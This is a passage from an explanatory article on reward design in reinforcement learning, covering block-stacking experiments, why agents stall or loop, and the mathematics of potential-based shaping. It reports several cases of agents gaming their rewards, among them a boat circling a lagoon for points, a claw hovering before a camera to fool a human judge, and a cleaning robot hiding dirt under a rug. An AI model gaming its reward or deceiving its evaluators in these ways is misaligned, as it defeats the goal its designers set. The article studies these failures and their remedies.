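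The other version added starting points between these two. The researchers let a controller that could already stack run for a random number of steps, then handed the arm to the learning agent. An attempt could begin with the hand near the brick, with the brick in the air, or just before the end of the task. They also shortened the training attempts to 50 steps, but still tested the agents on the whole task with 150 steps.

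This was enough for the sparse reward to work. All the agents learned to stack robustly within 1 million steps. Learning with the full set of rewards and ordinary starts had taken a little under 10 million. With 16 arms working at once, that is less than an hour of movement instead of almost nine.

An agent that starts just short of the goal will sometimes succeed by chance, and value can then spread back to the earlier starting points. Unlike stage rewards, this method does not change the reward function. The agent gets no reward for lifting the brick, so it gains nothing by flipping it or holding it in the air.

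The tenfold saving leaves out the work of training the controller that supplied the starting states, perhaps with the same stage rewards that the method makes unnecessary. The researchers note that a human demonstrator could replace this controller. In either case, the agent gets the designer's knowledge of the task from examples of how to do it instead of from a list of rewards.

In a final test of 1,000 random starts for each task, the trained agents grasped the brick in 99.2% of attempts, stacked a brick already in the gripper in 98.2%, and completed the whole task in 95.5%. The experiments were run in simulation, where the exact positions of both bricks are available. The researchers expected the results to carry over to a physical arm, but noted that finding the bricks might require extra equipment.

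### Stacking since 2017

Later researchers stacked more blocks with fewer hints, though they usually replaced the hints with something else. *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Criteria Hindsight Experience Replay* (Lanier, McAleer and Baldi, 2019) used no demonstrations and directly compared a reward that changed only when every block was in place with one that rose as each block reached its position. With three blocks, the success rates were 95% for the first reward and 98% for the second. With four blocks, they were 0% and 79%. The researchers had the resources to test four blocks only with their complete method, but the comparison is unusually clean, and it suggests that intermediate rewards become more important as the task gets longer.

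That method had three other parts to help the agent find its first successes:

- Hindsight replay, which goes back over a failed attempt and treats the positions that the blocks actually reached as if they had been the goal.
- A curiosity bonus, an extra reward during training for moves whose results the agent predicts badly.
- A curriculum, or sequence of increasingly difficult tasks, in which the agent first moved blocks around, then started from partly built stacks, and only then built a whole stack.

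Standard hindsight replay, without the other two parts, and every version without the curriculum failed even with two blocks. As in the Lego study, starting partway through the task helped make a sparse reward usable.

In *Towards Practical Multi-Object Manipulation using Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Jabri and colleagues trained an agent to stack six blocks by rewarding it for each block in its place. The agent built the tower in 75% of attempts after 30 million steps, while an earlier system that learned partly from human demonstrations had managed 32% after 2.3 billion. The agent started with one block and moved on to more as it improved. It also used a type of neural network that can apply what it has learned about some blocks to others. An ordinary network failed with the same curriculum, and the new network failed when it was trained on six blocks from the start.

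Under this simple reward, a block counted as placed when it was within 5 cm of its target, whether or not the arm had let go, so the agent learned to hold the top two blocks in position instead of releasing them. Li and colleagues added a reward term to make the hand move away from the finished tower, and Lanier and colleagues used a similar bonus. The stacking condition in the Lego study also depends only on the brick's position, so an arm could earn the full reward without opening its fingers.

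More rewards don't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Achieving Goals using Reward Shaping and Curriculum Learning*, Anca, Thomas and colleagues (2022) rewarded an arm for approaching three cubes and moving them closer to their targets, with a one-time bonus for each cube it placed. With all the rewards available from the beginning, the agent had a success rate of 0% after 30 billion steps. They then made the bonuses available one cube at a time, adding the next when the agent succeeded in 90% of attempts. The success rate was still 0% when the cubes came in a fixed order, because the agent learned to handle the first cube and had to start again with the second. When the order changed at random between attempts, the success rate rose to 90% after 21.5 billion steps, or about 20 hours of computing.

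The most recent systems rely more heavily on the choice of starting states. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026), each attempt starts at random from one of four kinds of state: the hand somewhere above the table, the hand near the object, the object in a firm grip, or the object close to its goal. A program generates these states, so nobody has to demonstrate the task or arrange the starts in order of difficulty. The reward isn't purely sparse, since it includes terms for bringing the hand to the object and the object to the goal, but the terms and their weights are the same for every task.

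The agent can skip any stage it doesn't need. In a task with a drawer, the agent flipped the drawer over repeatedly and pushed it into the cabinet, without ever learning to grip it firmly. This was a legitimate solution because the drawer ended up where it belonged. In another task, the arm picked up a table leg and pressed it against the table to get a better grip before screwing it in. An agent that gets a fixed reward for any grasp has no such reason to improve its grip, unless it has already learned what the next stage requires.

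*FlashRFCL* (Choi, Tao and Christensen, 2026) uses no intermediate rewards. Its agent receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and learns from a single demonstration of each task. Training starts near the end of the demonstration. When the agent succeeds reliably from one point, the starting point moves a few steps earlier, until the agent can do the whole task from the demonstration's first state. It then practises from other arrangements of the objects. Across 14 simulated tasks, including stacking one cube on another, the average success rate came close to 100% within an hour. The agent did almost as well when the demonstration included only the states, without the actions.

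This approach requires placing the robot and the objects in any chosen state at the start of an attempt, which is usually possible only in a simulator. Choi and colleagues therefore propose to train in simulation and transfer the finished policy to a physical robot. The procedure from the Lego study could run on a physical robot, because the demonstrator moves the arm and brick into each starting state by doing the first part of the task. The demonstrator would have to repeat that part before every attempt.

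## Why an agent stops partway or goes round in circles

The Lego arm failed by not attempting to stack, by flipping the brick and by gripping it badly. Agents in other tasks have gone round in loops. Whether such behaviour earns more reward than finishing the task depends on the size of the rewards, how often the agent can earn them, and how likely it is to succeed at the next stage.

| Failure | What the agent does | When it pays |
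| --- | --- | --- |
| Stalling | Stays in a rewarded stage | Staying earns more than moving on, allowing for the risk of failure |
| Looping | Undoes a stage and does it again | The repeated bonuses are worth more than finishing |
| False completion | Meets the measured condition without doing the stage | The fake earns the reward sooner or more reliably, and the real stage leads to nothing much better |
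| Unsuitable completion | Completes a stage in a way that spoils the next one | The easy way earns the same stage reward, and the next stage adds too little to justify the harder way |

The calculations below use a discount factor of γ = 0.99, so a reward 69 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one.

### Holding the brick forever

Suppose a robot arm receives 0.25 at every step while it holds a brick, with no time limit. Its return is

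0.25 + 0.99 × 0.25 + 0.99² × 0.25 + … = 0.25 / (1 − 0.99) = 25

If stacking the brick gives a single reward of 1 and ends the attempt, the arm gives up 25 to get 1. Stacking is worthwhile only if its reward is more than 25. This threshold is 2.5 at γ = 0.9 and 250 at γ = 0.999, so a designer who raises γ to make a distant goal count for more also makes holding the brick more valuable.

A longer move raises the threshold only if it interrupts the holding reward. If the arm keeps receiving 0.25 per step while it moves the brick into place, the threshold stays at 25 however long the move takes, because both options give the same reward until the brick arrives. If the reward stops for the last 20 steps of the move, the threshold rises to 25 / 0.99²⁰, or about 30.6.

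A time limit makes holding the brick less valuable. Holding to the end is worth 19.5 with 150 steps left and just under 1 with four steps left, so the one-time reward for stacking is worth more only at the very end. If stacking takes only a step or two, the arm does best to hold the brick until the last moment and then stack it, but it can time this only if its inputs include a clock.

### When a failed try ends the reward

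Now suppose the arm receives 1 at every step while the bricks are stacked, as in the Lego study. Without a time limit, a finished stack is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, four times as much as holding. An arm that always succeeds should therefore stack. But if a failed try knocks the brick out of reach, the arm gets nothing for the rest of the attempt. When a try succeeds with probability p, it is worth 100p on average, and it beats holding only if

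100p > 25, or p > 0.25

An arm that stacks successfully one time in five earns more by never trying. The threshold changes with the circumstances:

| Circumstances | Success rate above which trying pays |
| --- | --- |
| The try takes no time, and there is no time limit | 25% |
| The try takes 20 steps without reward | 31% |
| The same, with 150 steps left in the attempt | 33% |
| The same, with 50 steps left | 46% |
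| The same, with 30 steps left | 83% |
| The try takes no time, and after a failure the arm holds the brick again 50 steps later | 12% |
| The same, but 20 steps later | 6% |

If a try takes k steps without reward and the attempt has T steps left, the try is worth making when p × 100 × (γᵏ − γᵀ) > 25 × (1 − γᵀ). With 27 or fewer steps left, a 20-step try isn't worth making even if it is certain to succeed, because too little time remains to collect the higher reward. A deadline therefore discourages late stacking when the stack is rewarded at every step, but encourages it when the stack is rewarded only once.

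The chance to recover makes the biggest difference. If the arm needs m steps to get the brick back after a failure, trying is worthwhile when p is above (1 − γᵐ) / (4 − γᵐ). If recovery takes no time, any chance of success is enough. *Contact Is Not Capture* (2026) describes a task with both recoverable and permanent failures, in which a robot has to catch an object floating freely in space. The gripper can open and close again while the object is within reach, but once the object drifts past a set boundary, the robot can't get it back. The robot's only reward depends on whether it has a stable grasp at the end of 12 seconds, so a failed grasp doesn't reduce its reward if a later try succeeds.

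*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports stalling on physical robots. A trained network estimated the robot's progress through its task on a scale from 0 to 1. The simplest way to turn these estimates into rewards is to use the change from one estimate to the next. Suppose the robot has reached 0.9, and a failed try would permanently return it to 0.3. Success then adds 0.1 and failure subtracts 0.6, so, ignoring discounting, trying is better than staying put only if it succeeds more than about 86% of the time. A separate reward of 1 for completing the task would lower this threshold to about 35%.

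The researchers' full method, which uses a potential-based version of the reward, had an average success rate of 85.0% on three real-world tasks. When they removed the potential-based part, the rate dropped to 41.3%, and they report that the agent learned to reach "good-enough" states and then stagnated.

Agents in games face the same choice between collecting safe rewards and taking risks to advance. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising machine learning results, describes a 2021 contest for agents that play the dungeon game NetHack. The goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface, but agents succeed so rarely that researchers commonly train them on the game's score, which also rewards killing monsters and collecting gold. Many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels, killing monsters. Since the character's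 death ends the game, an agent that is likely to die further down may well score higher by staying where it is.

### Earning the same bonus again and again

A bonus that the agent can earn repeatedly creates a different incentive. Suppose an arm gets 0.25 each time it lifts the brick, and can drop it and lift it again every ten steps. Counted from the first bonus, the loop is worth

0.25 / (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 2.6

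An arm that lifts the brick once and stacks it on the next step for a single reward of 1 gets only 0.25 + 0.99 = 1.24. Another lap is worthwhile if it takes 22 steps or fewer. Anything that slows the loop, such as a brick that rolls away when the arm drops it, makes looping less worthwhile. A limit of 150 steps lowers the loop's value only to about 2.0, still above 1.24, so it wouldn't stop the looping.

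The best-known early case comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Randløv and Alstrøm first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned rewards while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

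*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduces the problem to a short row of positions. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step in the right direction gives an extra 3. A step forward therefore gives 2 in total and a step back gives −1, so going back and forth earns 1 every two steps. Without discounting or a time limit, this eventually adds up to more than any fixed reward for reaching the goal. With γ = 0.99, however, the endless loop is worth only (2 − 0.99) / (1 − 0.99²), or about 51, so an agent near the goal should go there. Whether a reward encourages looping can therefore depend on the discount factor.

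In *Shaping*, a lecture at Brown University, Parr (2024) describes a soccer robot that gets a reward for scoring and an extra reward for getting the ball. The robot "vibrates" beside the ball, touching it continually, and never tries to score. Each touch takes only a moment, so even a very small reward per touch can add up to more than the reward for a goal. Parr notes that the two rewards are hard to balance.

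A well-known example of an agent going round in circles comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), its researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect success in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

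Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. But the points were the game's own scoring system, which doesn't directly reward progress around the course, and the researchers hadn't added them to guide the agent. OpenAI does report that the boat scored more by circling than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way. Dharna and colleagues doubt that the agent would have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had had no lagoon. To judge a repeatable reward, a designer therefore has to check how quickly the environment lets the agent earn it again.

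Dharna and colleagues also report a loop in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which teams of agents fought enemy units. The designers rewarded damage to the enemies' health or shields, but some enemies' shields grow back. Instead of destroying these units, which would have ended the rewards from them, the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again.

### Faking a stage, or doing it badly

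A false completion earns the same stage reward as the real stage, so whether it is the better choice depends on how soon the agent can achieve it and what the real stage leads to. Suppose an arm can flip a brick in 5 steps or lift it in 20, and either one counts as a grasp and earns 0.25 per step. Flipping the brick and leaving it there is worth 23.8, while lifting and holding it is worth 20.4. But if the arm can stack the lifted brick 30 steps later and then receive 1 per step, lifting is worth 65.8, so flipping is better only while the arm can't yet stack.

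In other tasks, even a fully skilled agent does better by faking the work than by doing it. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a small grid in which a robot can pick up dirt and carry it to a bin, or cover it with a rug. The reward depends on a sensor that counts the cells without visible dirt. Picking up dirt and covering it both raise the count, and delivering it to the bin adds nothing further. On 20 random layouts, a hand-written program that covered dirt reached an average final count of 24.0, and one that delivered it reached 23.9. A trained agent covered two of the four patches of dirt and delivered none.

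An agent can fool a human judge in much the same way. In an experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, a person watched video clips of a simulated claw and chose the ones in which it seemed closer to grasping an object. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The experimenters solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

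In an unsuitable completion, the agent does complete the stage, so a stricter check for false completions won't catch it. If the arm earns a holding reward of 0.25 per step, it loses about 4.6 in reward by taking 20 steps to correct an awkward grip. *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* (2026) addresses a related problem in which a robot hand turns an object to a target position but ends up with too few fingers supporting it to continue. It adds a reward that falls if the grasp becomes less secure than it was at the start. Squeezing harder doesn't raise this reward indefinitely, because each contact's contribution levels off as the force increases.

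In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to lift a person from a bed and place them in a wheelchair. For comparison, they also trained agents with a simpler set-up, in which the transport reward depended only on the distance between the person and the goal. Only one of the five comparison agents succeeded in the longer version of the task. Two launched the person into the air, one carried them upside down by the ankles, and one flipped them in a full circle. The researchers' own method withholds the transport reward whenever the robot's body is too far from the person, so the robot can no longer earn it by throwing them.

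### Is stopping the best policy, or is the agent stuck?

The calculations so far treat the success rate p as fixed, but a learning agent's success rate depends on practice. Suppose an arm currently succeeds at stacking in 5% of its tries and would succeed in 90% after enough practice. Under the reward of 1 per step, a try is worth about 5 now and would be worth 90 later, while holding is worth 25. The best policy is to stack. But the arm correctly estimates that holding is worth more at its present skill, so it tries to stack only when random exploration leads it to. It therefore gets little practice and hardly improves, and if training gradually reduces exploration, the practice stops altogether.

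This arm behaves just like one that gets a single reward of 1 for stacking, but for a different reason. Under the single reward, even an arm that never fails should keep holding for as long as it can, whereas an arm with the per-step reward would earn more by stacking but hasn't learned how. The Lego agents that learned to grasp but not to stack had this second problem, since changing the starting points was enough for some agents to learn the whole task under the same rewards.

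Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested which of the two explanations applied to a simulated agent that looped. The agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the task reward, it had three artificial "needs": to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need grew with every step. The agent gained reward when its needs fell and lost reward when they rose. Some agents learned to drop the key and pick it up repeatedly, because each pick-up reduced the need to pick things up. This happened more often when the needs grew faster.

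The reward from the needs has a ceiling. It equals the fall in a quantity that starts at 0.75 and can't go below 0, so an attempt that never reaches the goal can't return more than 0.75. Metoyer then looked for better alternatives in 200 layouts of the grid, with γ = 0.99 and the fastest-growing needs. In every layout, at least one route to the goal returned 0.966 or more. Nine agents that had learned to loop returned −0.936 on average, because their other two needs kept rising while they relieved the first. Finishing was clearly better, and they hadn't learned to do it. (In 199 of the 200 layouts, the best route that Metoyer found did include dropping the key and picking it up again once. A single repeat paid, but endless repetition didn't.)

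In another test, Metoyer gave agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. Only 2 of 80 agents learned the task with this action available, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Again the best policy was to finish, using the action once or twice on the way. In a smaller grid where Metoyer could calculate the best policy exactly, the action improved the best possible return by less than 0.05. The agents hadn't learned to exploit it either, since their choices remained close to random. An easy source of reward can therefore disrupt learning even when it barely changes the best possible return.

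Obstacles can also leave an agent stuck. In another of Miller and colleagues' tasks, a humanoid had to carry a ball to a raised box and put it in. It learned to lift and carry the ball, but the reward rose fastest in a straight line towards the goal, which led into the side of the box. To get the ball over the edge, the humanoid had to leave that line. The researchers then rewarded it for following a rough path up and over the box, and it completed the task. In a similar task with the person and the wheelchair, agents followed such a path closely at first, then departed from it as they found better routes.

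The results don't always show which explanation applies. The drop to 41.3% in the robot experiments could mean that stopping had become the better choice, or that the robots had too little successful practice at the last step. It is also unclear which explanation applies to the Pacman agent with the survival reward.

### Which remedies work for which cause

If stopping or looping really earns the most reward, the designer has to change the rewards or the rules of the task, because more training or better exploration won't help. A larger reward for finishing can help, as can a reward at every step after the task is complete. For loops, the designer can give the bonus only once or take it back when the agent undoes the stage. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces some well-known shaping failures to rewards that aren't based on differences in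 a potential. Potential-based shaping removes the gain from such loops.

Demonstrations help in the boat race only if they replace the reward. OpenAI suggested that an agent could learn by imitating people, most of whom would try to finish the race. An agent that only imitates is not rewarded for circling in the lagoon. But one that starts from demonstrations and then trains on the score can still learn to circle there.

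A stuck agent needs successful experience of the next stage. This can come from demonstrations, from attempts that start partway through the task, or from a reward that guides the agent from one stage to the next. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025) changes the scale of the stage rewards as robots learn to pick up and carry an object together. The robots also receive rewards from later stages early on, which encourages them to move towards the target while still lifting. They can learn to pick the object up again after dropping it, provided that drops happen during training.

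Changing the size of the rewards can also help a stuck agent, but only if the agent sometimes succeeds. If the stack gave a reward of 10 per step instead of 1, trying would be worthwhile at any success rate above 2.5%, and the arm that succeeds in 5% of its tries would start to practise. An arm that has never stacked a brick would still have no evidence that trying is worthwhile. Metoyer found that a small penalty could also make the easy reward less distracting. When each use of the reset action carried a penalty of 0.01, 3 of 20 agents learned the task, and when the penalty was 0.1, all of them did.

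Osei's cleaning robot needed help with both problems. Potential-based shaping already guided it towards the dirt and the bin, but this kind of shaping doesn't change which policy is best under the underlying reward, and that reward made covering dirt as good as removing it. Osei therefore added a penalty of 2 for covering dirt and for ending an attempt with undelivered dirt. The robot was unlikely to discover the long sequence of actions needed for delivery by chance, so half of each training batch came from demonstrations. In a test on a single layout, the final robot covered no dirt and delivered two of the four pieces. In an earlier version of the method, new experience gradually overwrote the stored demonstrations, and the robot's performance fell back towards that of the original agent.

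## Potential-based shaping: rewards that cancel out over a whole attempt

Holding a brick forever and dropping it again and again can both pay for the same reason: the designer rewards the arm for entering a promising state but charges nothing when the arm wastes the opportunity. Potential-based shaping adds the missing charge. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a number that says how promising the state is, and adds

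F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to the next state s′. A step to a better state earns roughly the difference between the two potentials, and a step back costs roughly the same.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this addition never changes which policies are optimal. This holds for any Φ, even a badly chosen one.

### Two proofs and a converse

The first proof adds up the shaping rewards of a whole attempt. For three steps, through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted total is

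(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This is called a telescoping sum. After n steps the total is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), whatever happened in between. If the attempt never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential stays within fixed limits. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't influence, because it depends only on where the attempt started. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount.

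The second proof works on the Q-function and shows what happens at each decision. Klassen sets it out in a few lines. It starts from the equation for the best policy without shaping:

Q*(s, a) = the average of [ r + γ × the highest Q*(s′, a′) ]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and subtract it again:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = the average of [ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ × the highest (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

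This is the same equation for a task whose reward is r + F, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. The optimal Q-function of the shaped task is therefore Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Subtracting Φ(s) shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Klassen adds that the identity holds for every policy, not only the optimal one. If a policy's return is 0.1 below the best possible without shaping, it is still exactly 0.1 below the best possible with shaping.

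Ng and colleagues showed that any added reward that isn't potential-based may lead to suboptimal policies unless the designer knows more about the environment. For each such reward, there is some environment in which it makes the wrong policy best, though it may do no harm in a particular task. The Lego rewards of 0.125 and 0.25 per step, for example, aren't potential-based, but stacking was still the best policy under them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

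### Holding the brick at a price

Suppose a robot arm gets a task reward of 1 for stacking a brick, and stacking it ends the attempt. The designer sets Φ = 0.5 while the arm holds the brick and Φ = 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99.

| What the arm does in this step | Shaping reward |
| --- | --- |
| Picks up the brick | 0.99 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.495 |
| Keeps holding it | 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.005 |
| Drops it | 0.99 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
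| Stacks it | 0.99 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, plus the task reward of 1 |

An arm that already has the brick and holds it forever loses 0.005 per step, for a discounted total of 0.005 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.5, which is exactly the potential of the grasp. Counted from the step in which the arm picked up the brick, the penalties start one step later and total 0.495, which cancels the reward for picking it up. It takes 69 steps of holding to cancel half of that reward.

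The arm also earns nothing by looping. Picking up the brick and dropping it on the next step gives 0.495 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0, however quickly the arm repeats it. If the arm stacks the brick on the next step instead, it gets 0.495 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.99, the same as the task reward alone discounted by one step.

A one-time bonus of 0.5 for grasping would also stop the loop, but an arm that never stacked the brick would keep the bonus. With potential-based shaping, that arm ends up with no total reward, the same as an arm that never touched the brick.

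### Choosing the potential

The theorem permits any potential, but some help much more than others. The ideal is Φ = V*, the value of each state under the best policy. The shaped value of every state is then 0. The best action has an expected shaped reward of 0 and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent can tell them apart by looking one step ahead. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) point out in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that a good potential therefore allows a much lower discount factor. They describe earlier work that trained directly on hardware with γ = 0, although it needed a higher γ when the value function used for shaping was too inaccurate.

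A designer who knew V* would have no need to train the agent, so in practice Φ is a rough estimate of it. Ng and colleagues tried this in a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step gave a reward of −1, without discounting. A move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise, so each attempted move towards the goal made about 0.8 squares of progress. Their estimate was

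Φ(s) = −(number of squares to the goal, without diagonal moves) / 0.8

They also tested a potential half as large, which gets the direction right and the size wrong.

For tasks with stages, they placed numbered flags in the grid. The agent had to collect flags 1 to 4 in order and then go to the goal, which makes five subgoals. If k is the number of subgoals completed and t is an estimate of the steps needed for the trip, the potential is

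Φ(s) = −((5 − k − 0.5) / 5) × t

The formula is based on the assumption that the subgoals take about equally long, and it includes the 0.5 because the agent is assumed to be, on average, halfway to the next one. With t = 40, the potential is −36 at the start, rises by 8 with each flag to −4 after the fourth, and is 0 at the goal. The agent therefore receives 8 for each flag and 4 for reaching the goal, a total of 36, which is the final potential minus the initial one. The agent's state has to include which flags it has collected, since otherwise the same square would have several potentials. Ng and colleagues also tried a more finely tuned estimate. They report that potentials based on distance and on subgoals can substantially reduce learning time.

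The right scale depends on the task reward. If the only reward is 1 for stacking, the potential of 0.5 for holding the brick would be accurate if that reward were 69 steps away.

### Potentials at the end of an attempt

A robot's attempt ends after a finite number of steps, n, so the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains, and its value depends on where the agent ends up. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible final states. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of 0, the agent receives 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. It therefore prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, even though only the second has any task reward.

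Grześ solves this by setting the potential to 0 in whatever state the attempt ends. The agent then gets 0 for the first final state and 100 for the second. An earlier proposal to give no shaping reward for the final step doesn't work, because the states just before the final ones could have the same misleading potentials, and the agent would already have collected the difference.

Time limits cause this problem in almost any task, because an attempt can stop in any state. Suppose the arm is holding the brick with one step left. If it tries to stack the brick, it succeeds with probability p and otherwise drops it.

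| Last step | Potential stays at 0.5 if the arm still holds the brick | Potential set to 0 at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep holding | −0.005 | −0.5 |
| Try to stack | p − 0.5 | p − 0.5 |
| Trying pays if | p is above 49.5% | p is above 0 |

In the middle column, the arm keeps its reward for partial completion. In the right-hand column, it loses the 0.5 whatever it does, so only the task reward matters. If the time limit stops an attempt in a state from which other attempts continue, the designer changes that state's potential only for the attempt that stops there.

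The final potential should not be set to 0 when the training program treats the time limit as an interruption and adds an estimate of what the agent would have earned afterwards. By the Q-function identity, a correct estimate is already lower by Φ(sₙ) than it would be without shaping, so the leftover potential cancels. Setting the potential to 0 as well would subtract it twice.

The same reasoning explains why a constant time penalty isn't neutral. With Φ = 1 everywhere, F is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 at every step, so a penalty of 0.01 per step is potential-based as long as attempts never end. If they can end, the penalty on the final step has to be 1 instead of 0.01 to keep the discounted total the same however long the attempt lasts. Without that larger final penalty, the agent loses less reward by ending the attempt early. This is useful if attempts end only when the stack is finished, but not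 if they also end when the arm knocks the brick off the table.

According to Grześ, the earlier proof by Ng and colleagues left the shaping reward undefined in goal states, where the agent no longer acts, but did not consider the potential of those states, which affects the reward for the step before. A non-zero potential there is harmless if there is no discounting and all attempts end in the same state, because it adds the same amount to each attempt's total reward. Grześ extends the analysis to several agents learning together, where a non-zero potential in the final state can create a new Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

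### Paying for progress without discounting it

A simpler reward for progress is the plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). It looks like potential-based shaping, and it is the same thing if the agent doesn't discount. But if the agent learns with γ below 1, the sum no longer cancels. The agent gains γᵗ⁻¹Φ(sₜ) by entering a state at step t and loses γᵗΦ(sₜ) by leaving it one step later. A small part of each potential remains, and the total is

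−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) × [ Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γⁿ⁻²Φ(sₙ₋₁) ] + γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ)

A rearrangement makes the meaning clearer:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [ γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) ] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The first part is potential-based shaping, which doesn't affect the best policy. The second is a stage reward given at every step. At γ = 0.99, the designer in effect adds a reward equal to 1% of the agent's current progress each step.

Tan and colleagues, whose robots learned from estimates of their progress, derived the sum in 2025 and concluded that an agent rewarded with the plain difference learns to seek out and maintain states of high progress instead of completing the task. The derivation is correct, but the conclusion needs an extra condition. An agent that stands still at Φ = 0.8 receives 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 at every step. If it finishes the task and reaches Φ = 1, it receives another 0.2. By the formula, staying at 0.8 forever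 is worth 0.008 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.8 from the moment of arrival, and staying at 1 is worth 1. Ending the attempt at Φ = 1 is also worth 1, because the final state counts in full. An agent that can finish safely should therefore do so as soon as possible.

The plain difference does harm when the last step is risky, as when a failed try would set the robot back from 0.9 to 0.3. If an agent is at Φ = 0.8 and a failure would permanently return it to 0, trying is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 80% without a task reward, or above 40% with a task reward of 1. With potential-based shaping and the same task reward, any chance of success makes trying worthwhile. But potential-based shaping needs a task reward, because on its own it gives every policy the same total reward and so no reason to finish.

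The other danger is early progress that can't lead to completion. For example, one way of gripping a part might bring the agent to Φ = 0.7 in the first step but make completion impossible, while a careful way shows no progress until it completes the task at step 50. With plain differences alone, the bad grip is worth 0.7 and the careful way is worth 0.99⁴⁹, or about 0.61, so the agent should choose the bad grip. It would choose the careful way if that took 36 steps or fewer, or if completion also brought a task reward of 1.

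Tan and colleagues' experiments fit this narrower account. Their tasks included insertion and assembly, in which a clumsy last movement can undo earlier progress. Success dropped without the potential-based form, which supports using the formula with γ for such tasks but doesn't show that plain differences make agents stagnate in general. Their proof of invariance assumes that attempts never end, so on a real robot invariance depends on the potential in the last state.

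### What the theorem does not promise

The theorem compares policies after learning is over, so it doesn't cover how long learning takes. Wiewiora showed that potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing an agent's initial value estimates. Suppose two agents learn by Q-learning. The first receives shaping rewards and starts with the estimates Q₀(s, a). The second receives only the task reward but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). If both have the same experiences, every update changes their estimates by the same amount.

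To see why, take the brick example and suppose that all of the first agent's estimates start at 0 and that each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way to its target. When the first agent picks up the brick, it receives a shaping reward of 0.495, so its estimate for that action rises by 0.0495. The second agent receives no reward, but it already estimates the value of holding the brick at 0.5. Its target is therefore 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, and its estimate also rises by 0.0495. The two agents' estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so the agents also choose each action with the same probability under all the common rules for choosing actions.

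A potential therefore acts as an initial estimate of each state's value, which experience gradually corrects. Wiewiora warns, based on earlier results, that if these estimates are too low, the time an agent needs to first find the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In environments without randomness, estimates that are too high avoid this, because the agent keeps trying options that look promising until experience lowers their estimates. So a potential that undervalues the states on the way to the goal can make learning slower than no shaping at all. According to the Brown University lecture, a badly chosen potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but the damage is limited because the best policy stays the same.

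The correction can take a while. Suppose the potential has the flaw from the Lego study and gives 0.5 to a brick that is only upside down. Flipping the brick can't be the best policy, since the arm eventually loses all the shaping reward it gained. But if the arm leaves the brick there, and each update again moves the estimate a tenth of the way to its target, it takes about 690 updates to remove half of the mistaken value. Each update removes only a thousandth of what remains, because the target depends mainly on the agent's estimate for the next state, which is equally mistaken. During that time the arm has a reason to keep flipping bricks, and the theorem doesn't rule this out because it only covers which policy is best, not what the agent does while learning.

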